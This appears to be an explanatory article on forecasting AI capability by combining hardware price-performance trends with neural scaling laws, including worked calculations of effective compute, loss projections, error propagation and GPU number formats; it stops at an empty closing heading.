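# Forecasting AI Capability by Multiplying Cheaper Hardware and Neural Scaling Laws

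## The argument and the quantities it combines

Compute-based forecasting projects what AI systems will be able to do from the amount of computation used to build them. In its simplest form, the argument has two premises. The first is that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows each year, and has done so at a fairly steady rate for decades. The second is that AI models improve with more training computation, along a curve regular enough to extrapolate. A forecaster who accepts both premises can estimate how good models will be several years from now without knowing which inventions will produce the improvement.

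Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, an article for Time magazine, gave the popular version of the argument, that progress is "predictably driven" by compute, data and algorithms. Training compute has grown from about 700,000 arithmetic operations for the Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 neural network that learned to tell whether a card was marked on the left or right, to an estimated 21 septillion (2.1 × 10²⁵) for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. Forecasters measure such growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and this increase is between 19 and 20 orders of magnitude.

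### Training, loss and benchmarks

Almost all current AI models are neural networks: layers of simple processing units joined by connections, where each connection has a numerical strength called a weight or parameter. Training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, consists of adjusting those strengths when the model makes mistakes. The adjusting takes arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as the multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means a speed, operations per second, and "compute" on its own sometimes means the chips themselves.)

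As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token of text, according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). A token is a word or a fragment of one. Asterisk's *How Hardware Affects AI Progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on at least 300 billion tokens, so by this rule its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

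In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model works through a very large body of text or code and at every position assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average penalty for such predictions on text that the developers held out of training. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is zero for complete certainty in the right token, 0.69 for a probability of one half and 2.3 for one in ten. The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero, because nobody could predict every next word of a text from the words before it. The irreducible loss is the part that no amount of compute or data would remove.

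Loss is useful to forecasters because it falls regularly. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows a power law in compute, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. With their fitted numbers, ten times the compute gives a loss about 11 percent lower. A formula of this kind, fitted to a series of training runs, is called a scaling law, and the number that sets the percentage (about 0.05 here) is its scaling exponent. Each further 11 percent reduction takes another tenfold increase in compute. Even slow, steady improvement in loss therefore requires compute that grows exponentially, which is why forecasters study growth rates.

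Few people outside a laboratory care about loss itself. To find out whether a model can write working software or answer a chemistry question, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. Researchers can work around this with a capability index, which is a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks, or with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

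According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use (inference compute), and less from larger models alone. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions. Much of the inference compute goes into long written reasoning before the model answers. A scaling law for pretraining loss covers neither post-training nor inference compute, so a forecast based on that law alone omits much of what developers now do to improve models.

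### Three meanings of "Moore's law"

Moore's law is the usual name for the premise that computing gets cheaper, but people use the name for transistor counts, chip speed and computation per dollar, which have changed at quite different rates.

Moore's law was originally a claim about the number of components on a chip. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) found that the number that minimized the cost per component had been doubling roughly every year, and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The trend rested on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. In 1975 Moore slowed the predicted pace to a doubling every two years. Transistor counts kept to about that pace for more than half a century, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), but transistor density has grown markedly more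 slowly since 2020, according to Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*.

For decades, chips got faster as their transistor counts grew, because smaller transistors also switched faster. But a chip's power consumption rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage, and by about 2004 engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep faster chips from overheating. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) estimated that single-processor performance grew about a hundredfold per decade before 2004 and forecast about twofold growth per decade afterwards, with transistor counts still rising exponentially.

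The forecasting argument depends on computation per dollar, or price-performance, usually measured in FLOP per second per inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware. A laboratory with a fixed budget gets the same training run whether its FLOP come from denser chips, better-designed chips or a larger number of cheap ones. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, recommended tracking speed per unit cost because it includes every kind of engineering improvement, not only smaller transistors.

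Price-performance can therefore keep rising when the other measures stall. According to Soft Machines, smaller transistors account for only a fraction of the advantage that Nvidia's H100, a chip behind much of the AI boom, has over earlier generations. Much of the rest comes from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic on them. Conversely, the cost of a single transistor stopped falling in 2011 even though chips kept gaining transistors, according to industry figures cited in Asterisk. So Moore's law has ended for some of these quantities, but that weakens the forecast only to the extent that it affects the price of a FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, gives a long-run improvement in that price of about 1.5 times a year, sustained over six decades.

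### Projections from hardware alone

The first forecasts of this type relied on little besides the trend in hardware price-performance. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started from the retina, which does work similar to that of known computer-vision programs. He estimated that the retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second, and that a program needs about 100 instructions for each, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) in total. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Extending the price trend, he expected machines of that power to cost around $1,000 in the 2020s.

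Kurzweil counted connections instead. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected that much computing to be available for $1,000 around 2023. If an instruction and a calculation are roughly comparable, his estimate is 200 times Moravec's. The dates nearly coincide because both thought that computing power per dollar was doubling about every year in the late 1990s, and at that pace a 200-fold increase takes less than eight years. Exponential forecasts are much more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the target. By 2009 Moravec had pushed the date back to 20 or 30 years away, apparently because price declines seemed to have slowed. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* found no evidence of such a slowdown and judged recent prices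 to be in line with the earlier estimates.

Hardware prices alone are not enough to forecast AI, partly because budgets also change. In Moravec's data, AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Their budgets shrank about as fast as hardware prices fell, so the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998) calls this "the long stall".

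The other gap was that a price curve doesn't show how well a program will perform on a machine as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil conceded that the hardware was "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come largely from scanning and copying the brain. The 2020 scaling laws filled part of this gap with an empirical relation between training compute and a measured property of the resulting model. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

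### The full chain

The modern calculation multiplies dollars spent by computation per dollar to get training compute. It then multiplies training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year to get effective compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance, relative to an earlier method. If a new technique reaches the old result with a third of the FLOP, each FLOP counts as three. A scaling law converts effective compute into loss. The forecaster must then relate loss to performance on tasks, and that performance to a milestone such as the automation of research.

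The early links appear in previous work. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed that hardware and algorithmic gains multiply. Compute in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold, which implies a 25-fold gain from algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) writes the same links as nested functions, in which money yields operations and operations yield performance. This form is more cautious than plain multiplication, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

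In a current example of the calculation, Genewein and colleagues multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year. The table applies their unrounded factors to a training run of GPT-4's size. The starting cost is $100 million, the minimum that Henshall reports, all treated as spending on computation. The loss in the last row is only illustrative because it is calculated with an exponent that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to far smaller models.

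| Quantity | Starting run | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | $100 million | $250 million |
| Computation per dollar | 2.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Training compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 (base year) | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Loss | starting value | about 11 percent lower |

Cheaper hardware is the smallest of the three factors. Improving 1.5-fold a year, it would take between five and six years to deliver the tenfold gain that all three factors together deliver in one. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) makes a similar point with different numbers. Training compute had been doubling every six months, or growing 16-fold in two years, while chip efficiency only doubled in that time, so spending must have risen eightfold, or nearly threefold a year. That increase reflects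 investors' decisions and has little to do with semiconductors. Hardware and algorithms also differ in who benefits from an improvement. A better algorithm applies to every chip already installed, while a better chip helps only those who buy it, and the economic model in *GATE* (2025) includes this difference.

The 3 for algorithms is probably the least well supported of the three numbers. Genewein and colleagues support it with two studies of image recognition, both of which found lower rates. Hernandez and Brown measured a doubling every 16 months, or about 1.7 times a year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 estimate as a doubling roughly every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year. The DeepMind report also cites a newer estimate of about 6. Replacing the 3 with 1.7 or 6 changes the annual growth factor from 11 to roughly 6 or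 22. Over ten years, the low figure compounds to a factor of about a hundred million and the high one to some 30 trillion. The report acknowledges that the uncertainties compound, and places tenfold at the lower end of published estimates.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes it as plausible that compute, data and algorithmic efficiency will keep growing at recent rates for five years from 2025. Forecasts built this way are influential enough that Sarma and colleagues treat "compute-centric models" as a standard family. As of early 2026, the central estimates from these models put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

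The argument has much less arithmetic to offer on how effective compute leads to a milestone of that sort. Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of compute fairly tractable to forecast, but its translation into capability hard. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the effective compute, then tenfold annual growth in effective compute produces one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, the same growth multiplies ability by ten each year. Part of the difficulty is that "ability" has no natural unit, so which description fits can depend on the choice of scale.

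Sarma and colleagues suggest a milestone that an observer could check, the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. To forecast when that will happen, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much effective compute it requires. Moravec and Kurzweil based their estimates on the size of the brain. A scaling law can't replace those estimates by itself, because it predicts a loss, and nobody knows from first principles how low the loss must be for an AI system to do research.

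## The arithmetic of the projection

The one-year calculation extends to any horizon with a few lines of algebra. The first line gives training compute:

C = S × P × U

S is the money spent on computation, P is the number of FLOP a dollar would buy if the chips always ran at peak speed, and U is the share of peak speed that the training run achieves. Engineers tend to count chips instead of dollars. Asterisk writes the same quantity as training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilization, and puts utilization at 30 to 75 percent at best, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Raising utilization from 30 to 75 percent would multiply compute by 2.5, but U can't exceed 1, so it can't sustain exponential growth. The examples below hold it fixed.

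P needs a conversion because price-performance measures speed per dollar, while a training run needs a total number of operations, which a chip delivers over years of service. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, made this conversion by assuming a $5,000 chip and a service life that depends on how fast newer chips improve. The service life is about three years if chips improve by 30 percent a year, and 12 years if they stop improving. If the rate of improvement is steady, the service life stays constant, so FLOP per dollar grows at the same rate as speed per dollar.

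The second line gives effective compute, F, where A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year:

F = A × C

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) formalized this in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They took a scaling law that depends on a model's parameters and training tokens, and multiplied each quantity by a factor that grows exponentially with the calendar year. A newer model then performs as if it had more parameters and data than it does. Since compute is about six times parameters times tokens, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data.

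The third line is the scaling law, where E is the irreducible loss, α the scaling exponent and k a fitted constant:

L − E = k × F^(−α)

The left side is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can still remove. Now suppose that F grows exponentially at a rate g, so that after t years it equals its starting value times e^(gt). Substituting that into the scaling law gives

L − E = (L₀ − E) × e^(−αgt)

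where L₀ is the loss at the start. Reducible loss shrinks exponentially, at the rate α × g. Here g is the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor: 0.35 for a doubling every two years, 1.39 for fourfold annual growth and 2.30 for tenfold. Logarithms turn products into sums, so g is also the growth rate of spending plus that of FLOP per dollar plus that of algorithmic efficiency.

With an exponent of 0.05, reducible loss halves every 40 years at the slowest of those three rates, every 10 years at the middle one and every 6 years at the fastest.

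The output of the AI field as a whole has also grown much more slowly than computing. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that computing resources doubled roughly every two years, while AI papers and patents doubled every ten. They explain this fivefold difference in doubling time with an exponent of 0.2 on computing, which they took from the share of research organizations' output that goes to capital instead of staff. But scores on machine-learning benchmarks doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, so the explanation fits papers and patents much better than it fits benchmark scores.

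### A ten-year example

DeepMind's language model Chinchilla is a convenient starting point because *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes both the model and a well-known scaling law. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP by the rule of six.

Suppose first that the budget and algorithms stay fixed while hardware price-performance doubles every two years. After ten years, or five doublings, the same budget buys 32 times the compute. The new run uses 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the estimate for GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible loss, the loss is multiplied by 32^(−0.05), or about 0.84, so it falls by about 16 percent.

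That exponent comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who knew that a law without irreducible loss couldn't hold forever. Two of their fitted trends contradict each other at large scale, so they concluded that the laws must break down at or before roughly 10⁴ petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), a figure they considered uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Chinchilla's training run used about two-thirds of that compute, so the example applies the law near the scale where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to fail.

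The Chinchilla formula includes a floor. For N parameters and D tokens it is

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first number is the irreducible loss, the second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. The 2022 paper rounded its published exponents. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found more precise values (0.3392 and 0.2849) in its source files and showed that rounding the second one distorts the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. The figures here use the precise values.

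At the start, the three terms are 1.693, 0.085 and 0.142, for a loss of 1.921. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so 32 times the compute means multiplying each by the square root of 32, about 5.7. The second and third terms shrink to 0.047 and 0.087, and the loss falls by only 4.9 percent, to 1.828.

The table repeats the calculation for training compute growing fourfold a year and for effective compute growing tenfold a year. The last column uses a corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues, who reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. They estimate the irreducible loss at 1.82.

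| Growth of compute | Factor after ten years | Fall in loss, exponent 0.05 and no floor | Fall in total loss, Chinchilla formula | Fall in reducible loss, Chinchilla formula | Fall in total loss, corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years | 32 | 16% | 4.9% | 41% | 3.7% |
| Fourfold a year | about 1 million | 50% | 10.4% | 88% | 7.3% |
| Tenfold a year | 10 billion | 68% | 11.5% | 97% | 7.8% |

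The Chinchilla formula gives smaller falls in total loss, even though its exponents are larger, because they apply only to the reducible loss, which was 12 percent of Chinchilla's total. Parameters and tokens each grow only with the square root of compute, so the exponents must be halved, but the results, 0.17 and 0.14, are still about three times 0.05. No amount of compute could lower the total by more than 12 percent, so the tenfold scenario lowers it by only one percentage point more than the fourfold one, despite having almost ten thousand times the effective compute.

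So a forecast of loss in percent means little unless the forecaster specifies whether the percentage is of total or reducible loss. Reducible loss is more informative but harder to estimate precisely, because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for the irreducible loss, which is less than 2 percent of the irreducible loss but about a fifth of the reducible loss that their formula gives for Chinchilla.

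### Hardware's share of the growth

Because growth factors multiply, the natural way to split compute growth between cheaper hardware and higher spending is to count doublings, which add. Compute that grows fourfold a year for ten years doubles 20 times. If hardware price-performance doubles every two years, it accounts for five of those doublings, or a quarter. The other 15 must come from spending, which has to grow about 2.8-fold a year.

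Tenfold annual growth for ten years is about 33 doublings. Hardware still supplies five of them, or 15 percent. If spending again supplies 15 doublings, algorithms must supply the remaining 13, so their efficiency must improve 2.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues use a slightly faster hardware trend of 1.5 times a year, which would make hardware's share 29 percent of fourfold growth and 18 percent of tenfold growth.

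Suppose Moore's law ended in its price-performance sense, so that chips stopped getting cheaper, while the other two trends continued unchanged. Effective compute would then grow about sevenfold a year instead of tenfold. On these numbers, a decade's projected growth would take just under 12 years. A halt in spending growth would delay the projection far more.

These shares divide up the total gain, though, and are little evidence of what caused it. Laboratories might not have raised their budgets so fast if each dollar had bought less compute. And if new algorithms work best in very large training runs, some of the gain attributed to algorithms depends on the growth in compute.

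### How errors combine

An error in a growth rate compounds every year. If the true annual factor is 10 percent higher than the forecaster assumed, effective compute will be 10 percent above the forecast after one year and 2.6 times the forecast after ten.

With three growth rates, the total error also depends on whether the separate errors are correlated. Suppose the forecaster's estimate of each annual factor might be off by a factor of about 1.2 in either direction (a standard deviation of 0.2 in natural logarithms). Over ten years, an error of that size in one rate changes the result by a factor of about 7. Independent errors partly cancel, because some will probably be too high and others too low. Their variances add, so the combined standard deviation is 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35 a year, which becomes a factor of about 32 over ten years. If the errors were always in the same direction,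 their standard deviations would add instead, to 0.6 a year, and the ten-year factor would be about 400.

Both kinds of correlation are plausible. An investment boom can pay for more chips and more researchers at once, so spending and algorithms may both beat the forecast, or both fall short. Measurement error can produce the opposite correlation. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains, researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement in capabilities that growth in training compute doesn't explain. If they underestimate the past growth of compute, they will overestimate the contribution of algorithms, and the two errors will tend to cancel in the product. But the errors no longer cancel if the forecaster changes one of the rates, for example by assuming that spending will level off.

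Even a perfectly estimated trend wouldn't give a perfect forecast, since unpredictable events push the actual path off the trend and later years start from wherever it has ended up. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out both sources of error for technologies whose costs fall exponentially, and tested the result by making forecasts from past data for 53 of them. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is proportional to

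τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend. The second grows faster and exceeds the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of a transistor fell by an average of 39 percent a year, which makes it about 150 times cheaper after a decade. Their full formula gives a typical ten-year error of a factor of 2.4 when the trend is estimated from 37 yearly changes, and a factor of 6.4 when it is estimated from only five. The spending and algorithm trends in AI forecasts cover only about a decade, so the formula's two terms are about equal in a ten-year projection. Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger yearly shocks, so forecasts that extrapolate the fastest trends tend to have larger errors.

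Errors in compute look less serious when converted into errors in dates. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a 32-fold error moves a milestone by a year and a half. If it grows only as fast as hardware improves, the same error moves the milestone by ten years. This assumes that the forecaster knows how much compute the milestone requires, and that requirement is very sensitive to the scaling exponent. With no irreducible loss, halving the loss multiplies the required compute by 2^(1/α), which is about a million for an exponent of 0.05. Kaplan and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.057 from runs that they hadn't adjusted for batch size (the amount of text processed in each training step), and that value lowers the factor to about 190,000. Exponents ranged from 0.05 to 0.15 across the models and tasks that Douglas and Verstyuk reviewed, and at 0.15 the factor is only about 100.

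Forecasters can handle these uncertainties together by simulation. Epoch AI's model draws each growth rate at random from its own distribution and multiplies the results year by year. It then compares the product with a randomly drawn compute requirement for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast probability for a given year is the share of simulations that have met their requirement by then. The median year was 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 2025 and 2084. The model draws the growth rates separately, which treats their errors as independent, and positive correlation between them would widen the range.

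### What the calculation assumes

1. The input trends continue. For training compute to grow fourfold a year, spending has to rise about 33,000-fold in ten years. A $100 million training run would become a $3.3 trillion one, or nearly 3 percent of gross world product in 2023. Epoch AI's model caps spending on a single run, and its 80 percent range for the cap ends at about 1.5 percent of gross world product.

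2. The factors are independent and can be multiplied. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured several algorithmic improvements one at a time and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in compute over an older type of network, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. They also found that the largest improvement saves more at larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites this evidence against simple multiplication and describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms eventually stop helping until training compute catches up.

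3. The exponent holds beyond the fitted range. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models of up to about 16 billion parameters. Ten years of fourfold growth from Chinchilla would lead to a model with 72 trillion, about 4,500 times as many. They also saw a slight curve in the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss, so that fits to small runs and fits to large ones give different projections.

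4. Data suffice. The same 72-trillion-parameter model would need about 1,400 trillion training tokens, a thousand times as many as Chinchilla. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade, although they think that more advanced models might generate good training data themselves.

5. Loss tracks ability. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability. In the projection, reducible loss falls by a smaller amount each year. Yet Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that the best models' scores on a capability index rose in roughly a straight line over time. If both trends hold, each further point on the index corresponds to a smaller drop in loss than the one before.

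6. The gains come from pretraining. OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score on the group's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

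## How fast computing gets cheaper

Price-performance is a chip's speed divided by its price, and both are hard to determine. Analysts usually take the speed from the peak figure on the chip's specification sheet. Prices are harder to find because buyers of data-centre chips negotiate them privately. Estimates of how fast price-performance grows range from about 20 to 50 percent a year, and much of that range comes from different choices about what to count.

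### Estimates up to 2021

In the 25 years before 2017, the computation a dollar bought grew about tenfold every four years, or 78 percent a year. AI Impacts' *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017) checked whether that pace still held for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel and had become the cheapest source of computation. Based on peak specifications, computation per dollar for the most cost-effective GPUs was growing tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. Based on archived results from the benchmarking service Passmark, tenfold growth took 12 years, or about 21 percent a year.

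The data were poor. Grace (2017) explained in a summary of the work that errors that hardly matter in a trend spanning ten or fifteen orders of magnitude can obscure a few years of progress. Grace still thought the slowdown was probably real.

Epoch AI later assembled prices and speeds for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years across the whole set, every 2.95 years for the top GPU of each month, and every 2.07 years for the 26 models that researchers commonly used for machine learning. The last figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years, which includes the other two. The shorter doubling time may also partly reflect laboratories moving from mid-range chips to the best ones over time, which would make the chips they use improve faster than chips in general. For that reason, Epoch AI preferred a doubling time of about 2.5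 years.

These figures are for arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, which AI developers were already abandoning for shorter and faster formats. In a later note on *Trends in GPU price-performance*, a forum version of the same study, one of the researchers said that 32-bit arithmetic was the wrong thing to measure and that true growth was probably faster than Moore's law.

### Recent estimates

Epoch AI's newest estimate covers the chips that buyers actually paid for in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. For every quarter it computes

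performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

where the sums run over 24 types of chip. Speed here means peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so a chip gets no extra credit for doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long. A trend fitted to the 12 quarters rises by 49 percent a year in constant dollars, a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent.

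Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's new generation of chips. It rose 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the last, or 40 percent a year, so the fitted rate of 49 percent partly reflects when the jump happened. Three years of data with one major change of chip generation are weak evidence for a long-run rate.

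*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer series, with specifications for 102 of Nvidia's data-centre chips going back to the mid-2000s. Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic grew by 62 percent a year and launch prices by 15 percent, so speed per dollar grew by 41 percent a year. In 32-bit arithmetic, speed grew by 51 percent a year and speed per dollar by 31 percent.

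The table also includes an estimate for leading data-centre hardware by Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*.

| Estimate | Chips | Arithmetic | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, to 2017 | most cost-effective GPUs | Passmark benchmark | 21% | 3.7 years | 7-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | top GPU of each month | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years | 10-fold |
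| Epoch AI, 2006–2021 | GPUs used in machine learning | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years | 28-fold |
| Rahman, 2024 | leading data-centre hardware | not fixed here | 30% | 2.6 years | 14-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years | 15-fold |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2007–2025 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years | 31-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | all major AI chips, by spending | adjusted for bit length | 49% | 1.7 years | 54-fold |

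Genewein and colleagues used a factor of 1.5 a year, which matches the fastest of these estimates. Replacing it with 1.3 would cut a decade's hardware gain from 58-fold to 14-fold. With effective compute growing about tenfold a year, a shortfall of that size would delay a milestone by only seven or eight months.

### Why the estimates differ

Del Sozzo and colleagues chose one dominant product line because they thought Epoch AI's earlier studies gave too much weight to rarely used devices. Narrowing the sample further, to the fastest Nvidia chip of each year, raises growth in 16-bit speed to 69 percent a year. But the launch prices of those chips rose 23 percent a year, so their speed per dollar grew 2 to 3 percentage points more slowly than for the full set.

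Nvidia typically announces no official retail price for its high-end chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of their sample from the per-dollar analysis because those chips had no official price. Epoch AI instead used reported deals and executives' statements to estimate what buyers paid. It put the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, that price cut alone raised the chip's performance per dollar by 25 percent, an improvement that a study of launch prices would miss. An earlier Epoch AI method divided the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, so the result included the cost of the server and its internal connections.

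At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100, but it accounted for less than 3 percent of spending in Epoch AI's data. Weighted by spending, average performance per dollar was 2.3 times that of an H100. US export restrictions also affect this average. The H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export under those restrictions, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar but accounted for a tenth of spending in early 2025.

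Adjusting for inflation raises the measured growth rate because it raises the prices of older chips in today's money. Epoch AI's estimate rises from 45 to 49 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues used unadjusted prices, and adjusting for inflation of 2.5 percent a year would raise their estimate from 41 percent to about 44. The result also depends on the price index. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses US consumer prices, which reflect what else the money could have bought, while Epoch AI's server-based method used an index of producer prices in the data industry.

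### The effect of number formats

A computer stores each number in a fixed count of binary digits, or bits. Using fewer bits makes the number less precise, but the circuits that multiply it are smaller and there is less data to move, so a chip of a given size can do more operations per second. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic well, so manufacturers have added tensor cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once.

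Comparing two Nvidia chips, the P100 of April 2016 and the Blackwell Ultra of August 2025, shows the size of the effect. Epoch AI lists the P100 at about 11 trillion 32-bit operations per second and estimates that the Blackwell Ultra costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. The table compares the Blackwell Ultra's speed in several number formats with the P100's 32-bit speed. The 8-bit and 4-bit speeds come from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

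| Arithmetic on the 2025 chip | Trillion operations per second | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Apparent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 80 | 7-fold | 1.3-fold | 3% |
| TF32, tensor cores | 1,200 | 109-fold | 20-fold | 37% |
| 16-bit, tensor cores | 2,500 | 227-fold | 41-fold | 49% |
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 4,500 | 409-fold | 74-fold | 58% |
| 4-bit, tensor cores | 14,000 | 1,273-fold | 231-fold | 78% |

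Comparing the same two chips can give almost any growth rate between 3 and 78 percent a year. Epoch AI's adjustment for bit length gives a 37-fold gain per dollar, or 47 percent a year.

The TF32 row explains most of the difference between two estimates of how fast 32-bit speed grew. Del Sozzo and colleagues find 51 percent a year, but they count TF32 as 32-bit even though it keeps only 19 bits of each number, as Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) points out. Epoch AI treats tensor cores separately and finds 28 percent.

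The largest claimed gains come from comparing speeds measured in different number formats. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, originally described a 25-fold improvement in GPUs every five years. A 2024 version was a claimed thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on a Blackwell chip. The P100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, while the Blackwell figure is for 4-bit arithmetic and assumes sparsity, a technique that doubles peak speed when at least two of every four values are zero. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the 2024 version implies growth of 138 percent a year, far above anything in their own data.

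These gains are real for developers who can use the shorter format. Epoch AI credits tensor cores and new number formats with about half of the overall improvement in speed since they were introduced. But going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more remain before each number is a single bit. Accuracy is likely to set a limit earlier, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and training often needs more precision than running a finished model.

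Chip designers also get some of the gain by taking circuits away from other kinds of arithmetic, which they can do only once for each kind. The Blackwell Ultra processes 8-bit whole numbers at less than a tenth of the speed of the older H200, and it has less capacity for the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific programs need.

### Costs beyond the chip

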